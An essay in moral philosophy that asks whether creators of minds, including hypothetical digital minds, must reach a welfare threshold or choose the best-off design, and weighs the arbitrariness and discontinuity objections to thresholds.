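# Arbitrariness and discontinuity objections to welfare thresholds for created minds

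## What is a welfare threshold for created minds, and what is the alternative?

A *created mind* is any being with welfare of its own that someone deliberately brings into existence. *Welfare* is how well a life goes for the one who lives it, and zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for its subject. Choosing to have a child is the familiar way of creating such a being, but philosophers have begun to ask about digital minds, which would run on computer hardware. A company or laboratory might one day build one, and might have to choose among designs that would lead to better or worse lives.

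Under the *threshold standard*, creating a mind is permissible, as far as its welfare goes, if that welfare reaches a set level. Creating a mind with a very good life might still be wrong for another reason, such as the danger it would pose to others. The alternative is the *maximizing standard*, under which whoever creates a mind must choose the available design with the highest welfare.

Nobody has settled whether any AI system has welfare. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 experts on computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle, a 4.5% chance that one would exist by 2025, and a 50% chance that one would exist by 2050. The sample probably over-represents people who take the subject seriously.

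### Four designs

Suppose a laboratory intends to build one mind and has four designs to choose from. The designs cost the same, and the minds would affect other people in the same way. They differ only in lifetime welfare, and the threshold is 10.

| Design | Lifetime welfare | Threshold standard (10) | Maximizing standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | forbidden | forbidden |
| B | 10 | permitted | forbidden |
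| C | 11 | permitted | forbidden |
| D | 40 | permitted | required |

The figures are illustrative, and no existing scale would produce them. The laboratory's certainty about them is a stipulation that separates disputes about measurement and risk from the dispute about the standards.

The two standards disagree about B and C. Under the threshold standard, the one-point welfare gap between A and B determines whether the laboratory may go ahead, while the thirty-point gap between B and D has no effect on what it may do.

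The standards also give different results when there are fewer designs to choose from. If A is the only design the laboratory knows how to build, the threshold standard forbids building anything. The maximizing standard, taken literally, permits A as the best design available, and would also permit a mind with a welfare of −5 if that were the only option. It guides the choice among designs but not the decision whether to build at all, so a sensible defender will add a separate ban on creating minds with welfare below zero.

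Philosophers call settling for a good enough option *satisficing*, but "good enough" has two meanings that are easily confused. *Satisficing and substantive values* distinguishes absolute-level satisficing, on which an outcome must clear a fixed threshold of goodness, from comparative satisficing, on which it must come reasonably close to the best the agent could bring about. The threshold standard with its line at 10 is absolute. A comparative satisficer would presumably reject B and C when D is available, because 10 and 11 are far below 40. If D were unavailable, the same person might well accept A, because its 9 is close to C's 11.

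### Selecting children

Most of the existing argument concerns human reproduction. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation and genetic testing of embryos can sometimes choose which of several possible children to have. In 2009, the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Guy Kahane set out the main principles that might govern this choice.

- The minimal threshold view. In the version that *Affecting future individuals* describes, every reproductive choice is legitimate unless there is good reason to think the child's quality of life will fall below an acceptable level. Its adherents usually identify that level with a life not worth living, one in which extreme suffering outweighs everything good. If the line is at zero, all four designs pass.
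- The prevention of harm view. Parents should select against conditions that would harm the child, such as a serious disease. Lifetime totals do not settle how this applies to the four designs, since D's 40 could include a good deal of pain alongside much greater goods.
- The satisficing view. Parents should select a child whose life will be good enough, and need not look for the best. With the line at 10, B, C and D pass.
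- Procreative beneficence, the principle that Savulescu and Kahane themselves defend. Parents should select the child whose life they can expect, in the words quoted by *Is there a moral obligation to conceive children under the best possible conditions?*, "to go best or at least not worse than any of the others". Only D passes.

Procreative beneficence is the principle most similar to the maximizing standard, but it is weaker. Savulescu and Kahane claim only that parents have a "significant moral reason" to select the best-off child, which other considerations can outweigh. They also assume that the parents have already decided to have a child, so their principle, like the maximizing standard, leaves open whether to create anyone.

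The minimal threshold view and the satisficing view are the same kind of view with the line in different places. *First, Do No Harm*, a paper in reproductive ethics, notes that a weak satisficing principle may require only a worthwhile life, while a more demanding one may require a good life. Whether there should be a line is a separate question from which level, if any, a defender can justify.

### The non-identity problem

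A threshold appeals to many philosophers because of a puzzle about who could be harmed by a poor choice of which child to have. Derek Parfit (2017) illustrates it with two women in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*. Ruth is pregnant, and her child will die of a disease at forty unless she takes a painless treatment. With the treatment, the child will live to eighty. Refusing would plainly be wrong, because it would be much worse for her child. Clare has not yet conceived. If she conceives now, her child will have the same disease and die at forty, after a life that is likely to be well worth living. If she waits two months, she will conceive a different child, who will live to eighty.

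Most people think Clare ought to wait two months before conceiving, yet it is hard to find anyone she wrongs if she does not. A child conceived two months later would grow from a different egg and sperm and would be a different person. Waiting would therefore not have given the child who dies at forty another forty years, because he would never have existed. In an earlier version of the case, the mother has a passing illness that would leave any child conceived now with a handicap. Parfit observes in *On Doing the Best for Our Children* that when a surgeon removes a leg to save a patient's life, the operation does not harm the patient in any morally relevant sense. The handicap is likewise the only way this child can receive life.

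The *non-identity problem* is that a choice does not seem to harm someone who has a good life and would never have existed without it. The problem is especially serious for anyone who accepts what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Nonidentity Problem* calls the person-affecting intuition, the idea that what is bad must be bad for someone.

A laboratory choosing between B and D is in Clare's position. If it builds B, then B has a life worth living and could not have had D's life instead, while D does not exist and has no complaint. *First, Do No Harm* reaches the same result for parents who implant an embryo that will have asthma when a healthy one is available. Neither the child they have nor the child they might have had can object, nor can any third party. The paper allows that some acts are wrong although they harm nobody, but it finds no feature that would make this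 one wrong. Savulescu replies to satisficers that it is irrational to choose a lesser good when a greater one is available, but the paper notes that a choice can be irrational without being immoral.

However, the argument from the missing victim supports a line lower than 10. A mind built to design A, at 9, would also have a life worth living, and no more ground for complaint than B. If creating B is permissible because there is no victim, so is creating A, and the line drops to zero. The law draws the line in about the same place. In "wrongful life" suits, a child claims to have been harmed by being born, and on the account in *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?* someone has an interest in not being born only if their life is irreparably not worth living. Anyone who wants a threshold above zero needs a reason against creating A that does not depend on harm to A.

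Parfit rejected the whole line of argument, and his reason is the best starting point for the maximizing standard. He adds a third woman, Sarah, any of whose children would have the disease and die at forty. Most people think it is permissible for Sarah to have a child. Clare, if she conceives now, treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers. So if Clare acts wrongly and Sarah does not, the reason must be that Clare could easily have had a different child with a much longer life. The threshold standard looks only at the life created, so it has to judge both women alike. Parfit proposes instead that it is wrong to make things go much worse if some alternative would be worse for nobody, would violate nobody's rights and would have no other moral flaw. Since the four designs are stipulated to cost the same, his principle condemns choosing B over D. It would have less force if D were ruinously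 expensive.

Some philosophers accept the unwelcome conclusion that choices like Clare's are not wrong. David Boonin argues for this view and compares such choices with declining to give a small sum that would save a distant child's life, which most people regard as permissible even though giving would be better. He concedes that his view is hard to believe in larger cases, such as a cheap energy policy that centuries later kills tens of thousands of people who would not otherwise have been born.

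All of this assumes that each of the four designs would produce a different mind. In humans, a different egg and sperm produce a different individual, but digital minds have neither. Hause's blog post *Is it wrong to create an AI agent* illustrates the difficulty with a programmer who can set parameters to give an AI a "happy" or a "sad" disposition. The question is whether changing the setting replaces one AI with another or gives the same AI a different temperament. If it is the same AI, the programmer who picks the sad setting is in Ruth's position and makes an individual worse off than it would have been, so the non-identity argument for a threshold no longer applies.

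### The procreation asymmetry

A second idea, the *procreation asymmetry*, supports a similar conclusion. As Aaron (2023) states it in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, the fact that a life would not be worth living is by itself a moral reason not to create it, but the fact that a life would be worth living is not by itself a moral reason to create it. Jan Narveson summed up the thought behind this in the slogan that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Frick (2014) defends the asymmetry at length in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*.

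A natural explanation of the asymmetry is that someone whose life is not worth living can complain of having been created, while a happy person whom nobody created does not exist to complain. On this view, a laboratory that never builds D does nothing objectionable, although it forgoes a life of 40. But if the laboratory may decline to build D at all, it can seem odd that it must choose a life of 40 over a life of 11 once it decides to build something. The threshold standard avoids this oddity because it requires only that creators avoid making bad lives.

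The asymmetry does not require this, though. Clare is free to remain childless, but most people still think it would be wrong for her to choose the shorter life if she has a child. Several philosophers have tried to keep both judgments. Aaron holds that we have reason to prevent what is bad for individuals, and that it is bad for an individual's life to fall short of what members of its kind could achieve. A happy person who dies at thirty falls further short than one who dies at seventy, so we have reason to create the longer life instead of the shorter one, but no reason to create someone merely because they would be happy. Pummer argues in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* that happiness in a possible life permits us to create it but never requires us to, whereas we can be required to create a life with less suffering in place of another with more, even when both are worth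 living. So the asymmetry gives the threshold standard real support only when combined with the complaint-based explanation, which cannot account for the judgment about Clare.

### Having enough

The word "enough" also appears in theories of distributive justice. In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that each person should have enough and that economic equality has no moral importance in itself. If everyone had enough, it would not matter morally that some had more than others. In one of his examples, ten people each need five units of a resource to survive, but only forty units are available. All ten would die if they shared the units equally. Giving five units each to eight of them could save those eight.

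*Sufficientarianism* holds that what matters in distribution is that everyone has enough. In 2007 the philosopher Paula Casal separated two claims in it. The *positive thesis* is that it matters specially that people have enough. The *negative thesis* is that once people have enough, no further distributive demands apply. Someone who accepts only the positive thesis can give special weight to lifting people to the threshold and still care how they fare above it. The threshold standard resembles the two theses combined, because it makes reaching 10 decisive and leaves the laboratory free to choose among B, C and D. Critics therefore accuse it of indifference to gains above the threshold.

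The resemblance is limited because Frankfurt was writing about how to share goods among people who already exist. Sufficientarians ask us to raise those who fall below the line. Under the threshold standard, the laboratory should not create A at all, and nobody is left with too little as a result. An unbuilt mind has no claim comparable to a hungry person's claim to a fifth unit of food, so an argument that is persuasive in Frankfurt's setting needs a separate defense when applied to creation.

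### Thresholds for artificial minds

The idea of a welfare floor already appears in the debate about AI. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that AI reproduction must be regulated to prevent the creation of minds that would lack "adequately good lives". Children are usually protected by their parents' love, but profit-seeking firms and states may feel no such love for the minds they produce, and may produce them quickly, cheaply and in great numbers. Bostrom and Shulman add that a mind's life might fall short because others treat it badly or because of how it is made. In their view, the mind's own approval would not be enough to justify creating it, since a designer could engineer a miserable mind to be glad that it exists.

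"Adequately good" sets a threshold and does not require the best life available. Part of the appeal of such a standard for humans is that parents deserve latitude. Few of us think our parents did wrong by having us, even if they could have had a better-off child with a partner who had better genes. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that firms can claim the same latitude. In its central example, a company called OpenMind creates an AI called Emma for instrumental reasons, with no plan to love her or to promote her happiness for her own sake. Raising children is an important part of many worthwhile human lives, but a company has no life for Emma to enrich. The paper also denies that liberal autonomy supports OpenMind's freedom to create her, since the company acknowledges that she would endanger humanity and that guarding against this danger would mean restricting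 her freedom to procreate. A firm that wants to build B when it could build D therefore needs a better defence than the one available to parents.

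## Why should crossing a line change what is morally required?

With the threshold at 10, the laboratory may build design B but not design A, which is only one point worse, nor a design that reaches 9.99. In 2006 Richard Arneson, a critic of sufficientarianism, objected to moral theories of this kind, writing that a small change in the factors that matter morally "should not generate a large shift in what we morally ought to do". A year later Paula Casal made a similar complaint about how sufficientarians rank people's claims. She found it strange that people who reach the threshold "can suddenly plummet from having absolute priority to no priority whatsoever".

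Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, calls this the no-threshold objection, since these critics deny that any line could change what is morally required. Whether anyone can justify a line at 10 instead of 9 or 12 is a separate question, because even a well-justified line would separate lives that are almost identical.

Arneson's complaint is about what people ought to do, while Casal's is about how much weight a person's claim has. Most of the literature discusses how to weigh the claims of people who already exist, so its arguments need some adjustment before they apply to a laboratory deciding what to build.

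### Continuity

Economists call a precise version of Arneson's demand *continuity*. As Cato and Chung (2025) explain in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, continuity requires that when one distribution is better than another, it stays better after any small enough change to either. Sufficientarians who simply want as many people as possible to reach the line violate this. Suppose the line is at 10, and three people could have welfare of 10, 10 and 10, or else 10, 9 and 9. The equal distribution is better, because three people have enough instead of one. Now lower everyone in it by 0.01, or by any smaller amount. Nobody there has enough any more, so the unequal distribution becomes the better one.

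Cato and Chung want continuity partly because nobody can measure well-being precisely. If tiny differences can reverse a moral judgment, so can a measurement error.

The philosopher Ben Davies replied to an earlier paper of Chung's that sufficientarians can accept continuity in general while rejecting it for welfare alone, because two outcomes with nearly the same welfare might differ greatly in something else that matters, such as autonomy. Cato and Chung (2023), in *Why Not Prospect Utilitarianism Instead of Sufficientarianism?*, answer with a case in which the threshold itself concerns autonomy. Suppose two people have exactly enough autonomy. An outcome where each has a welfare of 50 is then better than one where each has a welfare of 20. But if both people have even slightly less autonomy in the first outcome, it becomes the worse one, because nobody in it has enough. Defining the threshold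 in terms of some other good only moves the discontinuity to that good.

### A jump, a drop and a bend

Not every threshold behaves like this one. Let *w* be someone's welfare, let the threshold be at *w* = 10, and let the *weight* of a gain be how much one more unit of welfare adds to the moral value of the outcome. A discontinuity can occur at the threshold in at least three ways.

- A *jump* in value. Reaching the line earns a bonus. The value of a person's being at *w* is *w* below the line and *w* + 100 from the line upwards.
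- A *drop* in weight. There is no bonus, but a unit of welfare counts for 1 below the line and only 0.1 above it. The value is *w* up to the line and 10 + 0.1(*w* − 10) beyond it.
- A *bend* in weight. Each further unit counts for a little less than the one before, all the way up, but the decline slows at the line. The weight is 3 − 0.2*w* below the line and 1 − 0.01(*w* − 10) above it. Both formulas give a weight of 1 at the line itself, so nothing falls suddenly there.

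| Break at the line | Value of a rise from 9 to 10 | Value of a rise from 10 to 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | 101 | 1 |
| Drop | 1 | 0.1 |
| Bend | 1.1 | 0.995 |

A jump at the threshold comes from what Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, calls a headcount principle, a rule to maximize the number of people above the line. A milder version is what Segall, in *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, calls strong sufficientarianism, on which benefits that lift someone over the line matter more than equally large benefits that do not.

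Segall's "weak sufficientarianism" is an extreme form of the drop. Any benefit below the line, however small and however few people receive it, outweighs any benefit above it. Casal's word "plummet" fits this view best, and the view violates continuity even though it includes no bonus for crossing the line. Helping someone a millionth of a point below the line takes precedence over enormous gains above it, but that precedence ends when the person reaches the line. A drop in weight from 1 to 0.1 is less severe, because a large enough gain above the line can make up for a small loss below it.

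Liam Shields's shift thesis literally describes the bend. He holds that once a person has enough, the weight of each further benefit changes at a different rate, and he calls this "a discontinuity in the rate of change". The wording also covers a drop, and Timmer notes that the negative thesis counts as one version of the shift thesis. But Shields illustrates his thesis with a form of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and there the weight bends. Someone who believes only in a bend need not worry about Casal's complaint, because a person's claim has practically the same weight just above the line as just below it.

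For the same reason, a bend does little to justify the threshold standard. It makes the step from A to B worth about as much as the step from B to C, but the standard treats those steps very differently.

### Why anyone would want a jump

The best case for a bonus for reaching the threshold comes from Frankfurt's example, in which ten people each need five units of a resource to survive and only forty units are available. If the units are shared equally, each person is one unit short. If eight people get five units each, the other two are each five units short. The total shortfall is ten either way, so a theory that only counts shortfalls cannot explain why saving the eight is better. If the theory also gives extra weight to the worst off, it favors equal shares, which would leave everyone to die.

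Cato and Chung (2023) propose a formula that adds up each person's shortfall and then subtracts a fixed amount for every person below the line, so its value jumps when someone reaches the line. They prove that if the fixed amount is large enough, the formula always favours getting as many people as possible to the line.

Frankfurt's example is persuasive because four units keep nobody alive, so the fifth unit makes the difference of a whole life. Value jumps at the line when measured against units of the resource, but the jump corresponds to a large gain in welfare, so Arneson would have no complaint. Cato and Chung point out more generally that continuity always presupposes a scale on which two situations are close together. The scores of designs A to D are already on the scale of lifetime welfare. If the extra point in B brought something as important as survival, B's score would be much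 higher than 10. So the reason for a bonus in Frankfurt's case does not carry over to the laboratory.

### Does any value stand behind the line?

Segall doubts that crossing the line has special value in any context, and he looks for someone who could benefit from it. His examples set the threshold at 20.

Segall argues that the special value of crossing the line can't be explained by a benefit to the person who crosses. He borrows a case in which a spoonful of caviar would give exactly as much satisfaction to a hungry homeless man just below the line as to a wealthy enthusiast just above it. Sufficientarians would give it to the hungry man, although it would benefit him no more than the other. The giver's compassion doesn't explain this preference, because sufficientarians also think the outcome is better when someone below the line strikes gold and rises above it by luck, where nobody has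 shown any compassion. A benefit to society as a whole doesn't explain it either. If the line falls between 19 and 21, sufficientarians prefer a situation in which two people have 21 and 22 to one in which they have 19 and 25, although the total is lower. Segall then considers impersonal values, finds none that fits, and concludes that sufficientarianism has no foundation.

This is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks that crossing a line makes the world better in some special way. But Segall restricts his argument to claims about which states of affairs are better, and says it has no direct bearing on sufficientarianism as a view about what people owe each other. The threshold standard is closer to that kind of view, because it is a claim about what a creator may do. A duty can be fully met even when doing more would be better still. Someone who owes ten pounds settles the debt by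 paying ten, even if the creditor would welcome an eleventh. To use this model, a defender of the threshold has to show that creators owe something similar to the minds they make.

### Reasons that run out

Philosophers call a reason or principle *satiable* if it can be completely satisfied. Timmer's example is the principle that people should be free from deprivation. Once someone is free from deprivation, calling them very free or extremely free from it adds nothing. Several sufficientarians, including Shields, have based their thresholds on satiable principles. They can answer Casal by saying that people who reach the line lose their priority because the reason for giving it to them has been completely satisfied.

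Nielsen (2017), in *Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift*, uses a similar idea to redraw Shields's thesis. He replaces the single bent curve with two lines, one for our strong reason to bring people up to the threshold and one for weaker moral concerns, such as fairness, which take over once people have enough. This makes the bend easier to explain, since two reasons can each change smoothly and still produce a bend where one becomes stronger than the other.

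Nielsen then asks how the two kinds of reason compare below the line. If we weigh them against each other, a strong fairness claim from someone above the line could outweigh the claim of someone still below it, and he thinks this sacrifices too much of what sufficientarians care about. He would give absolute priority to bringing people up to the line. But then the discontinuity returns, since even a tiny shortfall would outrank everything else.

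Satiability does not justify a jump either. Cato and Chung (2023) describe two ways in which a person's autonomy might depend on resources. In one, autonomy rises steadily until the person has enough and then stays level. The other is the same except that autonomy leaps by 100 at the point where the person has enough. Autonomy is satiable in both, but discontinuous only in the second. So we cannot infer how strong a reason was at 9.99 from the fact that it runs out at 10. Nielsen suggests that some values are all-or-nothing. If the line marked a value like that, the break would be in the facts. But a defender would have to say what a mind acquires between a welfare of 9.99 and one of 10, and it is hard to think of a plausible answer.

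I think Cato and Chung's point is more useful to sufficientarians than they intend. They present it as a criticism, but it also means that someone who bases a threshold on a satiable reason need not accept a discontinuity. If the reason against creating a deprived mind weakens as the deprivation shrinks, it can fall gradually to zero at 10.

### Do other theories have the same problem?

Timmer's bolder reply is that plummeting has nothing to do with thresholds. John Rawls's theory of justice has no sufficiency line of this kind, but it gives basic liberties absolute priority over equal opportunity, and equal opportunity absolute priority over the fair distribution of resources. If a society distributes opportunities fairly but liberties unfairly, someone whose liberties are already secure has no priority until everyone else's are secure, and may lose opportunities in the meantime. Timmer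 concludes that people plummet whenever a theory ranks one kind of benefit above another, so critics who accept such rankings elsewhere cannot object to them here.

He allows that some theories avoid the problem, chiefly those that measure everything on a single scale without a threshold, and he thinks few of them are attractive. But he seems to attribute the problem to too many theories. Someone might value both liberty and income and trade them off at a steady rate, so that a large enough gain in one always makes up for a small loss in the other and nobody plummets. Rawls's critics, most famously H. L. A. Hart, objected to absolute priority in particular, so pointing out that Rawls has the same problem does little to defend a threshold. The maximizing standard also avoids the problem, because it ranks designs on the single scale of welfare.

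Timmer proposes that a threshold may be part of the most plausible account of what people owe each other, and need not be a natural fact about when people feel content. The threshold standard must then be compared as a whole with its rivals, and a discontinuity is one drawback among others.

### Empty numbers

Nielsen thinks much of the case against thresholds rests on an illusion created by numbers. In one of Shields's examples, the threshold is 5 and some people are at 1,000. Nielsen supposes that 5 stands for a stable income, decent housing, good health, an autonomous life and good prospects for one's children. He says it would be meaningless to have all of that two hundred times over. In 2023 he extended the charge to the discontinuity objection. According to Cato and Chung, he holds that such counterexamples use "empty numbers" and rely on the assumption that it is always possible to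 add another unit of whatever matters.

Design D is the most open to objection of the four, since a welfare of 40 looks like having B's good life four times over. Lifetime welfare can be understood that way, because D's life might be as good as B's from day to day and last four times as long, much as Clare could have a child who lives to eighty instead of forty. A critic could still deny that extra years add welfare in proportion, but the number would have a meaning.

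The comparison between A and B does not depend on large numbers. Suppose two minds have the same life, except that one has an extra pleasant day, which is just enough to carry it over the line. The discontinuity objection already applies to these two minds. Nielsen can reply that only one of them is deficient, but that returns us to the question of how strong satiable reasons are just before they run out.

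### Keeping the line without the jump

Chung's alternative, *prospect utilitarianism*, keeps a special point on the welfare scale while making every judgment continuous. It borrows from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people evaluate gains and losses. On their account, people judge outcomes by their distance from a reference point, losses count for more than equal gains, and each further step away usually matters less than the one before. Chung puts the reference point at the sufficiency threshold, gives it a value of zero, and adds up everyone's resulting values.

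Chung applies this curve to resources, but it can be adapted to the four designs by setting value at √(*w* − 10) above the line and −2√(10 − *w*) below it. A then has a value of −2, B has 0, C has 1 and D has about 5.5. The step from A to B is worth twice as much as the step from B to C, but value does not jump at the line. The curve also gets steeper as it approaches the line from below, so it favours saving eight people in Frankfurt's example without any fixed bonus.

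A continuous curve can still be steep. On this version of the curve, a design at 9.99 has a value of −0.2, so the last hundredth of a point accounts for a tenth of the whole step from A to B. A curve with a gentler slope at the line would also meet Chung's conditions, but continuity does not require one. Arneson's worry about small changes with large effects can therefore still apply to a theory that meets the formal test.

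Prospect utilitarianism does not justify the threshold standard either. It is still a form of utilitarianism, so a laboratory that followed it would build D if it built any of the four. The line affects how much each gain is worth but does not make B good enough.

### Verdicts must flip, but wrongs can be small

The discussion so far concerns the value of outcomes or the weight of claims, but a laboratory also needs to know whether it may build a given design, and the answer is either yes or no. If designs can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, then under any theory that permits some designs and forbids others, the answer must change somewhere between two nearly identical designs.

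The maximizing standard has the same discontinuity. If D is the best available design, the laboratory must choose it. If an engineer then finds a design with a welfare of 40.01, a hundredth of a point above D's, building D becomes wrong. Arneson said that such a small difference should not change what someone ought to do. Read literally, his principle rules out every theory that sorts acts into right and wrong, so it must apply to something that comes in degrees. The natural candidate is how serious a wrong is, or how much a person should give up to avoid committing it.

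Suppose the seriousness of the wrong in creating a mind equals the mind's shortfall from the relevant standard, and is zero if there is no shortfall. Under the maximizing standard, building D is then only slightly wrong, because D falls only 0.01 short of the best. A defender of the threshold can say the same about creating minds that fall just below it.

| Design | Welfare | Shortfall from the threshold (10) | Shortfall from the best design (40) |
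|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 31 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| C | 11 | 0 | 29 |
| D | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Building A is one point worse than building B on either measure, but the measures differ on whether building B is wrong at all. A design at 9.99 would fall short of the threshold by only 0.01. Building a design therefore stops being wrong at 10, but the seriousness of the wrong falls gradually to zero as designs approach that point.

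The seriousness of a wrong need not be proportional to the shortfall. Mulgan (1994), in a doctoral thesis on whether consequentialism demands too much, sketched a theory in which the rightness or wrongness of an act is not proportional to the value of its outcome. If seriousness grew with the square of the shortfall, for example, it would be 0.01 for a design at 9.9, 1 for A, and 225 for a mind with a welfare of −5, so near misses would hardly matter and creating a miserable mind would be a grave wrong.

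Grading also makes measurement errors less troubling, because a laboratory that aims for 10 and misses by half a point does something only slightly wrong. Grading limits what the laboratory must spend as well. If improving A to reach the threshold were cheap, the laboratory ought to do it, but it would not have to ruin itself for the last hundredth of a point. A defender who insists that every shortfall is equally serious, perhaps because it violates a right, must accept that the laboratory should be willing to spend as much to lift a design from 9.99 to 10 as to lift one from 1 to 10.

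The graded view has a drawback when the laboratory could build either A or D. Building A would create a life 31 points worse than building D would, yet on the threshold measure the wrong has a seriousness of only 1. Anyone who finds that too lenient could treat building A as a much graver wrong. But if seriousness changes gradually, building B instead of D must then also be a grave wrong, even though the threshold standard permits B. To keep that permission, the defender must either accept that building A instead of D is a minor wrong or let seriousness change very sharply between 9 and 10.

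## Is there any level that can be defended as the right one?

A laboratory that treats near misses as minor wrongs still needs a figure to measure them from, and the figure of 10 has so far been a stipulation. Critics of sufficientarianism doubt that anyone can do better than stipulate a threshold, because a defender of any line will have no good answer when asked why it should not be higher or lower. Timmer calls this the arbitrariness objection. Robert Goodin raised it in 1987, in the article that followed Frankfurt's essay in *Ethics*, and Arneson and Casal have pressed it since.

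Arneson made one version of this objection against the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein, who wanted people to have enough resources for "meaningful agency". Arneson replied that agency comes in degrees and that "there is no unique level of agency that generates distributive-justice imperatives". The same seems true of welfare. Each extra unit may matter a little less than the one before, but if the importance of extra units never changes sharply, no point on the scale is the obvious place for a threshold.

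This objection combines two complaints of very different weight. One is that there is no reason to set the threshold at exactly 10 rather than 9.9. The other is that there is no reason to set it near 10 rather than near 0 or 30. Segall makes much the same distinction when he sets aside the difficulty of drawing the line and asks what value underlies it.

The complaint about the exact figure is mild. Moving the line from 10 to 9.9 changes the verdict only on designs between those two levels, and if wrongs grow with the shortfall, building one of those designs was at most slightly wrong. As Timmer points out, people can also agree that certain incomes clearly amount to deprivation without agreeing on an exact poverty line. The complaint that even the general region is arbitrary would be serious if true. With the line at 0 the laboratory may build all four designs, and with the line at 30 it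 may build only D. If nothing favours one of these lines over another, the threshold standard gives the laboratory no guidance.

Davies (2023), in *What Do 'Humans' Need?*, describes two ways to reply. A defender of a threshold can accept that the line has to go somewhere and that its position will be somewhat arbitrary, or look for a level at which a small change makes a large moral difference. Finding such a level would answer both the arbitrariness and discontinuity objections, and philosophers have proposed several.

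### Worth living, or minimally decent

Zero is the easiest level to defend against the charge of arbitrariness, because lives above it are good for those who live them and lives below it are bad. But it is hard to say when a life is worse than no life, since not existing isn't a condition anyone can be in. Steinbock (2009), in *Wrongful Life and Procreative Decisions*, relies on a test from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. Feinberg imagines a representative who cares only about the child's interests and tries to take the child's perspective. If an incurable condition dooms all those interests to defeat, it would be irrational for the representative to prefer that the child exist. Steinbock thinks we can be confident of this about a newborn only if the child faces excruciating pain and will die too soon to develop any compensating abilities.

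Few lives are bad enough to fail this test, and Steinbock argues that it permits too much. In her main example, a couple's son, Junior, has an inherited disorder and will probably need a bone marrow transplant. The couple have a frozen embryo that is a perfect tissue match, so they hire a surrogate to carry it to term. They name the child Donor. They don't neglect or abuse him, but they suppress any affection that might make it harder to use his organs. Donor is lonely, but he neither wants to die nor regrets having been born. His life is above zero, but Steinbock thinks his parents have wronged him.

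The example is persuasive but doesn't prove much about the right level. A plan to use a child for spare parts would be appalling even if the child turned out to be very happy, so someone who defends a threshold of zero can condemn the plan without changing the threshold.

Steinbock has a better argument, based on the difference between ending a life and starting one. People cling to life even in great misery, so the standard for ending a life has to be very strict. Before conception there is nobody to cling to life, so a condition that would never justify killing an infant can be an excellent reason not to conceive one. This shows that we shouldn't use the standard for euthanasia when deciding whom to create. It is less clear that the threshold should be above zero, because even a mind at 1 gets a small benefit from its life. To support a higher threshold, Steinbock needs the further claim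 that creators owe more than a small benefit, and she argues that children have a right to more than a life barely worth living.

Steinbock puts the line at a *minimally decent life*, one with a reasonable promise of the things that make human lives good, such as pleasure, learning and relationships. She adds that the parents must be able to love the child and care for it properly. These goods are a reason to set the line above zero, since a mind might enjoy faint pleasures all its life while learning nothing and knowing nobody. They don't determine an exact point, however. Steinbock expects near-universal agreement that a child with asthma would be well above the line, but thinks reasonable people will disagree about cystic fibrosis or spina bifida.

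Other philosophers with the same concern draw the line elsewhere. Trisel (2012), in *How Best to Prevent Future Persons From Suffering*, contrasts Jeff McMahan, who asks that a child's life be "objectively worth living", with Eduardo Rivera-López, who thinks it is wrong, other things being equal, to create a child who will have any non-trivial disability or disadvantage. David Archard asks for a reasonable prospect of enjoying a good number of the rights in the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which include education, leisure and an adequate standard of living. John Harris called it "astonishing" that this would oblige the very poor to have no children, and Steinbock agrees. Harris could not have given a reason for rejecting Archard's line if every level were as good as any other, so his objection counts against the complaint about the region, even though the proposals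 are far apart.

### Contentment

Frankfurt's answer was that people have enough money when they are content, or when it is reasonable for them to be content, with no more than they have. As Chung (2016) explains in *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?*, such a person may still mildly prefer to have more but has no active interest in getting it. Davies thinks attitudes like this are well suited to finding a non-arbitrary level, because a small change in someone's circumstances can be enough to make them content, and becoming content makes a real difference to the moral status of their situation. He says the same about a lower point, where people stop finding their situation intolerable.

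People need different amounts to be content. Chung uses Frankfurt's case of ten people and forty units of resources, in which each person needs five units to survive. He supposes that Andy, who has modest tastes, is content with six units, while Jay, who has expensive tastes, needs twelve. To make the most people content, one would divide all forty units among the six who are easiest to please. The other four would die, although forty units could have kept eight people alive.

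A laboratory can choose the tastes of the minds it creates, so it could create only minds like Andy. With forty units it could run six minds that are content with six units each, but only three that need twelve. A company required to create only contented minds would therefore have a reason to make undemanding ones, and might go on to make minds that are content with almost nothing.

Whether this would be cheating depends on what welfare is. If a life goes well exactly to the extent that its subject is content, the company has found an easy way to make good lives. If welfare also depends on things like friendship or understanding, the company has made the mind easier to please without making its life any better. Frankfurt's word "reasonable" does not rule out the second possibility, because a mind's contentment can be unreasonable only if some other standard determines how good a life has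 to be, and that is the standard this section is trying to find.

### Freedom from duress

Axelsen and Nielsen (2015), in *Freedom from Duress*, base their standard on what every human life needs. They hold that people have enough when they are free from significant pressure against succeeding in the central areas of life, such as health, education, respectful social relations and political freedom. Pressure is significant if it would impede "any normal human being's ability to succeed". This standard is higher than meeting basic needs, which they regard as enough for survival but not for success.

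Axelsen and Nielsen use two imaginary societies with the same level of welfare to argue against relying on contentment. In Succeedia, everyone has enough freedom in every central area. In Squandaria, many people are unhealthy, uneducated or badly treated, but they have superb opportunities to count blades of grass, which they enjoy enough to make up the difference. Axelsen and Nielsen think that Succeedia is better, and that people in Squandaria could demand policies to make it more like Succeedia. A company that created digital minds with lives like those in Squandaria would fail to meet their standard, however happy the minds were.

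Freedom from duress does not correspond to any single level of welfare. Each central area has its own threshold, and a surplus in one does not make up for a shortage in another, so design D could have a lifetime welfare of 40 and still fall short. Facts about human life help more in identifying the areas than in settling how much is enough in each, so a defender still has to say how much pressure is significant and how good someone's chances of success must be.

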